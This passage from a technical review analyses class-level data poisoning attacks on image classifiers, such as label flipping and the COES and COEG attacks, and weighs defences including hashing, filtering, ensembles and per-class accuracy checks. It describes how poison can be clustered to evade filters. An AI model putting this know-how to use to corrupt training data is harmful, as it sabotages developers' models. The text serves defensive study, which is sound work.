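The two most damaging attacks used the lowest ratios. Cars made up a large majority of the data, which probably helped Dahme's attack, while the networks in the last two experiments had already learned from clean data. Tolpegin and colleagues' attack benefited from the way they trained their model, in rounds with five participants chosen at random from 50. When 40% of all participants were malicious, malicious participants were the majority in about 31% of rounds, and the final model depended heavily on who took part in the last few rounds.

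Model size may matter less for whole classes than for small groups, since the differences between models nearly disappeared for the largest groups in *Fragile Giants*. But those groups came from two-class tasks, and no one seems to have repeated the comparison on whole classes in a task with ten or more.

### The label that the attacker assigns

An attacker might expect a classifier to mistake a dog for a cat more easily than for an airplane. *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning* (2023) describes an attack based on this idea. The attack finds the centre of each class's features and uses the class nearest to the victim class as the false label.

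Tolpegin and colleagues' results don't clearly support the idea that classes a clean model already confuses are easier to damage. They compared three pairs of CIFAR-10 classes. Out of 1,000 test images per class, the clean model mistook 200 dogs for cats, 56 automobiles for trucks and 16 airplanes for birds. With 40% of participants malicious, recall fell by 73 points on airplanes and 69.2 on dogs, and the researchers concluded that prior confusion doesn't necessarily predict damage. But 69.2 points was all the recall the clean model had on dogs. With 30% malicious, the attack removed about 72% of the clean model's recall on dogs, 59% on airplanes and 41% on automobiles. Dogs lost the largest share, as the idea predicts, but airplanes still lost more than automobiles, even though the clean model confused them less often.

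Three pairs are too few to settle the question, and because each has a different victim class, the effect of the label can't be separated from the effect of the victim. The results are also noisy. With 10% of participants malicious, the average loss on airplanes was 10.2 points in one set of results and 6.3 in another.

The study of single images avoids the first problem by trying all nine wrong labels on the same pictures. Attacks on ships succeeded 67% of the time with the hardest label and 93% with the easiest, and attacks on frogs succeeded 83% and 98% of the time. To predict this difference, the researchers calculated how large a single training step would have to be for a clean model to give the image the wrong label. The easiest label needed a smaller step than the hardest in eight of the ten classes, all except cats and horses. The calculation requires only a clean model's weights,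 so an attacker or a developer could also average the step size over a whole class, but no one has tested whether that average would predict the damage to the class.

Theory doesn't settle the matter either. *Targeted Label-Flipping and Oversampling Attacks on Federated Conditional GANs* (2026) analyses networks that generate images of a requested class. When an attacker relabels images of one class as another, the generated images of the second class shift towards the first. When only a few images are relabelled, this shift is faster the more the two classes differ. But very different classes also start further apart, and a classifier may respond differently from a generator.

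Results for single images may not carry over to classes. MetaPoison found that trucks were the hardest CIFAR-10 class to get misclassified, but in the newer study airplanes, birds, ships and horses were all harder to attack than trucks when the attacker used the hardest label. So the ranking of classes seems to depend on the attack as well as the images. To find out what makes a class vulnerable, researchers would need to attack every CIFAR-10 class with each of its nine wrong labels, at the same poison ratio and over several training runs.

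## Detecting and limiting class-level poisoning

Zhao and Lao discuss defences against their attacks but test none of them. A developer therefore has to judge each defence from tests against other attacks and from how class-oriented poison is made.

### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash is a short code computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the code. Dahme proposes a training pipeline that computes a hash for each recording from its identifier, label and files. It then combines the hashes in pairs, and repeats this with the results, until a single hash, called the Merkle root, represents the whole dataset. The developer signs the root. Before training, the software recomputes the root and stops if it doesn't match the signed one, so relabelling even one truck as a car would halt the process.

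Hashing and signing the data stops an attacker who changes it afterwards, for example by editing a spreadsheet of labels, but not one who supplies bad data in the first place. Zhao and Lao's attacker submits a picture of a frog with the label "airplane", and the developer would hash and sign that pair like any other. A dishonest labelling company could even sign its own false labels. Dahme lists such companies among the possible attackers, so Dahme's conclusion that cryptographic checks are the only reliable defence is too strong.

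*AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies, says developers must check that data are sound on arrival and, as a separate problem, prevent later changes. Hashes and signatures solve only the second problem. The guidance also recommends signed records of where a file came from and who edited it, but warns that these don't show whether the content is true. If a model stops recognising trucks after an attack, the developer can still use the records to find who supplied the truck images and remove everything from that source.

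### Comparing labels with images

A filter gives every training example a suspicion score and removes those with the highest scores. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang tested five filters in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018). One measures how far an example is from the average of its class, another how far it is from its fifth-nearest neighbour, and a third how badly a model trained on all the data fits it.

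Class-oriented poison might be easy to filter because its labels contradict its images. In the earlier example of a frog labelled "airplane", altering the image should strengthen the poison, but it also made the false label easier to detect by raising the pretrained model's loss from 1.90 to 4.61. A developer who is fine-tuning already has the pretrained model, and could use it to set aside every new image whose label it gives a very low probability. This would also remove some genuine images that the model misclassifies, which are the most useful for training. Under a COES attack, the filter would probably remove the mislabelled trucks but keep the other nine tenths of the poison, whose labels are correct.

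Counting labels might be enough to detect a COEG attack. In the test with 1,000 retraining images and α = 0.5, about 550 images would have the label "airplane" if the clean images were balanced across classes. Even at α = 0.1, there would be about 190, nearly twice the normal number. This check works only if the developer knows what mix of classes to expect.

People can also spot false labels. About 5% of the labels in the main COES test were wrong, so someone checking 60 random images would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one truck labelled "airplane". Poison with correct labels is much harder to recognise. *SAGE* (Han, Atefi and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of it.

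### Can the attacker evade a filter?

Zhao and Lao argue that filtering poisoned data offers little protection because Koh and colleagues showed how to evade it. With 3% poisoned data, Koh and colleagues raised a spam classifier's error rate from 3% to 24% despite the defences. They placed poisoned examples close together so that none looked isolated, and restricted the optimisation to examples the defensive filters would accept. Zhao and Lao say their own attacks could use the same techniques.

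The evidence supports this only weakly. Koh and colleagues also tested existing attacks that, like Zhao and Lao's algorithms, weren't designed to evade filters, and the filters stopped all of those attacks. Koh and colleagues also used linear classifiers with two classes, not neural networks with ten.

Evading filters would also conflict with how the COEG attack works. To pass a filter that compares features with labels, a frog labelled "airplane" would have to look more like an airplane to the model, but Zhao and Lao's algorithm deliberately makes it look less like one. Zhao and Lao also say that recent papers no longer treat filtering as a certified defence. Filters may still work without that guarantee.

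Placing poisoned images close together is a more serious threat. A filter called Deep k-NN removes an image if its label differs from the most common label among its nearest neighbours. Fifty exaggerated trucks labelled "airplane" may well be one another's nearest neighbours, in which case the filter would keep them. The developer could prevent this by looking for neighbours in the original CIFAR-10 training set, which contains 5,000 correctly labelled trucks. Closeness can also help reveal poison. *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* uses it against an attack whose poisoned examples lie unusually close together, and two of its four filters detected the poison perfectly on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

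### When the poisoned data are the only evidence

Jagielski and colleagues tested existing defences against their attacks on small groups. TRIM trains a model, removes the examples with the highest loss and repeats the process. SEVER removes examples with unusual gradients. The researchers told both defences exactly how many poisoned examples there were, which a real developer wouldn't know. The table shows how much accuracy four groups of faces lost when there were two poisoned examples for every clean one:

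| Group | No defence | TRIM | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48 points | −2 points | 17 points |
| 2 | 31 points | 6 points | 17 points |
| 3 | 29 points | 19 points | 18 points |
| 4 | 24 points | 26 points | 18 points |

TRIM almost undid the damage to two groups but didn't help the fourth. If the model has already learned the false labels, the correctly labelled examples have higher loss, so TRIM removes them instead of the poison.

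Defences against backdoors did no better. Activation clustering divides each class's features into two clusters and discards the smaller one. In a test on faces, it found all the poison but also discarded so many clean images that the training set shrank by a quarter. The attacked group still lost 18.8 points of accuracy, compared with 22.2 without the defence. Spectral signatures, which looks for outliers among the features, found 45% of the poison, and the group's loss of accuracy rose to 29.0 points.

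Jagielski and colleagues also proved that some learners can't be defended. The proof assumes that the data consist of k separate groups, that there are two possible labels, and that the learner gives each group the most common label among that group's own training examples. The attacker copies every example in the smallest group and gives the copies the opposite label. The group then has equal numbers of both labels, and nothing in the data shows which are genuine. The smallest group in a dataset of n examples has at most n/k members, so the attacker needs at most n/k poisoned examples. For 1,000 examples in five groups, the limit is 200. If the smallest group makes up only 1% of the population, 20 will almost always be enough.

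The result doesn't cover learners that use what they learned from one group to classify another. Real networks seem to do this to some extent, since none of the attacked groups fell to zero accuracy even when false labels outnumbered true ones by two to one. The result also doesn't rule out defences that use outside information, such as the carefully annotated validation set that Jagielski and colleagues suggest. Nor does it mean that an attacker can easily destroy accuracy on every class. Matching the number of correctly labelled trucks in CIFAR-10's training set would take 5,000 false labels, a hundred times as many as the COES attack used.

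### Two newer filters

De Gaspari, Hitaj and Mancini (2024), in *Have You Poisoned My Data?*, use a pretrained network to check labels. They build a characteristic vector for each image from the mean and variance of every feature map at each of the network's batch-normalisation layers. For each class, they compute a similar vector, called a centroid, from all the images with that label. They remove any image that is closer to another class's centroid than to its own.

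They tested the filter on CIFAR-10 with 50 fine-tuning images per class and 14% poison. The attackers slightly altered pictures of ships, without changing their labels, to make the model classify one particular frog as a ship. The filter reduced the attack's average success rate from 100% to 3.67% and kept the model's accuracy within 0.1 percentage points of a model trained on clean data. A rival method, EPIC, stopped every attack but lowered accuracy from 89.5% to below 74%.

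De Gaspari and colleagues didn't test class-level availability attacks or false labels. COEG images should be easier to catch, because an exaggerated frog labelled "airplane" resembles a class other than its label. But the method computes its centroids from data that includes the poison. In the largest COEG test, about nine tenths of the images labelled "airplane" would have been something else, so their centroid would have been a blend of other classes and the filter might have removed real airplanes. Computing the centroids from the original training data would avoid this. The method would also need adapting for Zhao and Lao's VGG-9, which has no batch-normalisation layers.

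SAGE, the method that Han and colleagues propose, relies on a few images that an expert has checked. For CIFAR-10 it needs only 22: two clean images from each class and two poisoned ones. A network trained on a separate dataset computes features for every image. SAGE then measures how similar each training image is to the 22 verified ones and calculates a score:

score = Σ exp(τ · similarity to each poisoned example) / Σ exp(τ · similarity to each verified example)

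The filter removes images that score 0.5 or more. An image equally similar to all 22 examples, 2 poisoned and 20 clean, scores 2/22, or 0.09. With τ at 13, one of two values the paper gives, an image with a similarity of 0.9 to the poisoned examples and 0.6 to the clean ones scores 0.83.

Against three kinds of targeted attack on CIFAR-10, SAGE found at least 480 of the 500 poisoned images on average in every setting. It also removed about 270 to 505 clean images. At most 5% of the attacks then succeeded, compared with 15% to 100% without a defence. SAGE was less effective on Tiny ImageNet, where it found 126 of 250 poisoned images, and against four backdoor attacks, where it reduced success rates from about 90% to between 13% and 46%.

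SAGE removed about 200 clean images when Han and colleagues took the same number of clean examples from each class, but 1,500 to 2,200 when they chose the examples at random. They don't report which classes the removed images came from. If most came from one class, the filter itself could lower accuracy on that class.

SAGE hasn't been tested on class-level availability attacks either. Its score depends only on the image, so a truck gets the same score whether its label is "truck" or "airplane". SAGE therefore can't detect plain label flipping. It might recognise Zhao and Lao's images by their alterations, but that would need a test.

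### Training several models and voting

A developer who can't find the poison can limit how many models it affects. *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (2022) lists ensembles, groups of models that make predictions together, among the methods for training on poisoned data. If the developer splits the data into separate parts and trains one model on each, a poisoned image can affect only one model. Suppose 50 models vote on a picture of a truck, with 35 votes for "truck", 10 for "airplane" and five for other classes. Each vote that changes from "truck" to "airplane" reduces the lead of 25 by two, so the attacker has to change at least 13 models' votes to make "airplane" win, which takes at least 13 poisoned images.

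That is a weak guarantee against an attacker with 50 mislabelled trucks, and a random split leaves the poison fraction about the same in every part. But Zhao and Lao's results suggest that splitting could help. With half the images poisoned, the COES attack lowered accuracy on trucks about a tenth as much when the retraining set had 100 images instead of 1,000, so ten models trained on 100 images each might lose few of their correct answers. They would also learn less from the clean images, so much of this protection would come from training less. Splitting the data by contributor could work better, because an attacker with one account would then affect only one model.

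Zhao and Lao suggest bagging, which trains each model on a random sample of the data, with repeats allowed. A sample as large as the dataset contains about 63% of the dataset's images, so each poisoned image is in the training samples of most models and the guarantee above no longer applies. They warn that running several models takes a lot of computation.

### Checking each class after training

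Zhao and Lao also suggest checking the model's accuracy regularly. This should expose a COEG attack, since even the smallest poison fraction they tested nearly doubled the error rate with 1,000 retraining images. A COES attack may hardly change overall accuracy when there are many classes, so the developer also has to check recall and precision for each class. The test images must come from a source the attacker can't reach, since false labels in the test set could match the poisoned model's mistakes.

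Dahme expects per-class checks to detect label flipping but not backdoors. However, the trigger made no difference in Dahme's backdoor experiment, so checking recall on trucks would have detected that attack too.

The number of test images needed for each class is roughly

n = [(z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₀ − p₁)]²

Here p₀ is the clean model's recall, which the developer must already know accurately, and p₁ is the recall after the attack. The value of z₁ depends on the false-alarm rate the developer accepts, and z₂ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting the drop. If a class's recall falls from 90% to 80% and the developer accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm, z₁ is 1.64 and n is about 70.

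Checking more classes creates more opportunities for false alarms. With ten classes and a 5% chance for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Keeping the total at 5% requires a stricter test for each class, and therefore more images:

| Classes checked | Images per class, fall from 90% to 80% | Images per class, fall from 60% to 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 150 |
| 10 | 125 | 285 |
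| 1,000 | 225 | 540 |

CIFAR-10's 1,000 test images per class are more than enough to detect a fall in a class's recall from 90% to 80%, but ImageNet's 50 validation images per class are too few. Checking 1,000 classes for a fall of that size would take about 225,000 trusted images. Larger falls take far fewer images to detect. The main COES attack roughly halved recall on trucks, and about 13 test images of trucks would be enough to detect that, even with ten classes to check. The developer could then go back to the pretrained model.

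The developer also needs to measure precision because recall doesn't show the damage to the class that receives the errors. To estimate the precision users will see, the developer has to weight the test results by how common each class is in use.

Per-class checks can also miss damage to a small group within a class, or to something that has no class of its own. *A Novel Latent-Class Attack and its Detection by Class Subspace Orthogonalization* proposes a test for the second case that doesn't require the training data. The test searches for an input whose internal features match none of the known classes but which the model still confidently assigns to one of them. For image classifiers, it can also produce a picture of the suspected hidden class for a person to inspect.
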